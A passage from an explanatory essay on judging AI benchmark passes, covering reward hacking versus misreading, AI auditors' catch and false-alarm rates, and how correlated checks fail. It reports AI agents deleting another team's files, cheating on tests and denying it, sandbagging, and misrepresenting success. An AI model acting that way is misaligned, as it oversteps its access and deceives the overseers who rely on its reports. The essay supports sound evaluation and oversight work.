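One of the scored cases could count as either cheating or solving the wrong problem. An agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary like this as reward hacking. By the editing test, it could equally be a wrong-problem pass, because the deletion would have been correct if the request had been to free up space regardless of who needed the files.

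Most honest misreadings show no sign of cheating. A model that counts novels instead of atlases hasn't tampered with anything or crossed a boundary. It would make the same mistake whatever it had learned about the grader, so its reward-seeking gap would be zero. The audit in *Occamy-1.0* explicitly excludes ordinary errors unless the model uses them to influence the evaluation, so a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs could still misread 10% of its tasks.

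Asking the model doesn't help much either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it. A model that has misread a question may also deny it because it hasn't detected the mistake.

### What an AI auditor's flags are worth

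Agents produce far more text than people can read, so developers increasingly have other models check it. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, could find the misbehaviour that human reviewers had labelled in METR's collection of agent transcripts. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the clean transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). OpenTools' summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports that GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking. It also gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches.

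The share of flags that are false depends mainly on how common cheating is, which varies widely. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one test set. Selena Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The table applies a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate to 10,000 runs at several base rates of cheating. Real auditors' error rates will vary between settings.

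| Share of runs with cheating | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 78 | 2 | 496 | 14% |
| 2% | 196 | 4 | 490 | 29% |
| 8% | 784 | 16 | 460 | 63% |
| 80% | 7,840 | 160 | 100 | 99% |

The ratio of 3,000 to 2,000 corresponds to a base rate of about 3%. At 2%, a reviewer who needs 20 minutes per flag would spend about 229 hours on the 686 flags, with 163 of those hours going to false alarms. That much review may be reasonable before a major release, since reading all 10,000 runs would take more than 3,300 hours, but it would be much too slow for an agent waiting for permission to act.

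Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors suit estimates of how common misbehaviour is, but not settings where someone must catch nearly every case. Even the estimates need care when misbehaviour is rare. An auditor that flags 6.86% of runs implies a base rate of

(6.86% − 5%) / (98% − 5%) = 2%.

If the true false-alarm rate is 6% instead of 5%, the same calculation gives 0.9%. The error rates have to be measured on transcripts like the ones in the audit, with enough clean examples to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that a panel of three models raised no false alarms on 102 legitimate submissions, which rules out only rates above about 3%.

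These figures come from audits for cheating and sandbagging, so they don't apply to misreadings, and there is reason to expect worse results for those. METR used AI auditors to review about 1,300 transcripts when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. An auditor that does this may also accept the agent's interpretation of the task, which an audit for wrong-problem passes has to check first.

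### Combining checks

Two imperfect checks can be much better than one, provided that they fail on different work. Suppose each misses 20% of bad passes. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they share one misreading and miss exactly the same passes, the second check adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%. Between these extremes, two checks with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation of ρ between their misses jointly miss

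*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, that is 12%. The hard problem set has 50 sound passes and 80 wrong-problem passes. Checks with independent errors would leave about 3 of the 80, and checks with fully shared errors would leave 16. Ignoring false alarms, wrong-problem passes would make up 6% of the remaining passes in the first case and 24% in the second.

Adding more judges from the same model family soon stops helping. Suppose that 15 of 100 bad passes contain a misreading that every judge in the family shares. Each judge also misses 5 of the other 85, independently, so its overall miss rate is 20%. Two such judges both miss about 15.3 of the 100, and adding a third lowers that only to about 15.0. If the third check instead comes from someone who has worked out the intended question separately and who misses 20% of the bad passes that the first two judges miss, about 3 get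 through.

A second judge should also get its interpretation of the question from a different source. Two models from different developers are still a weak check if both work from the same faulty rubric or from the solver's own summary of the task. A stronger pair would be a model that reads the problem text and a person who has the author's note on the problem's purpose. In code, that person could be a maintainer, and in formal mathematics, someone who knows the original conjecture.

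Published evidence on combining checks mostly concerns cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared several ways of detecting reward hacks in programming tasks. An AI judge worked very well on unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. A second check may therefore add little even when it works well on its own. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* uses one panel of models to confirm each hack and another to try to spot it from the submission alone, and cautions that the two panels' errors may be correlated. A team can measure this by giving both checks the same known bad passes and counting how many both miss.

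Extra checks also add false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 10% of sound work, and either flag triggers a review, 19% of sound work goes to review.

### What to report with a pass rate

Anyone who publishes a pass rate as evidence about an AI system should give readers enough to judge the passes. A short statement can cover it:

- **The audited false-positive rate and its denominator.** The most useful denominator is accepted attempts. Wrong-problem passes and flawed-reasoning passes should have separate figures, with undecided cases on their own line.
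- **The sample size.** This includes how the auditor chose the sample, how many different problems it covers, and an interval for each rate.
- **Who interpreted the question.** It could be the author, an independent expert, the labellers or a model. The statement should also say whether the grader's rubric or tests came from the same source.
- **The share of ambiguous items.** These are tasks with more than one defensible reading, and readers need to know whether the grader accepted all of the readings or only one.

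The choice of interpreter can change the result considerably, as the disagreement between human and AI reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro showed.

For an invented benchmark, the statement might read: "The model passed 1,500 of 2,000 problems, with one attempt at each. Two people labelled 300 random passes. In nine, the model answered the wrong problem (3.0%, 95% interval 1.6% to 5.6%), in 15 its reasoning was flawed (5.0%), and six were undecided. The problems' authors wrote down the intended questions before the labelling began and had no part in writing the rubric. Eighty of the 2,000 problems (4%) had more than one defensible reading, and the grader accepted only answers to the author's reading."
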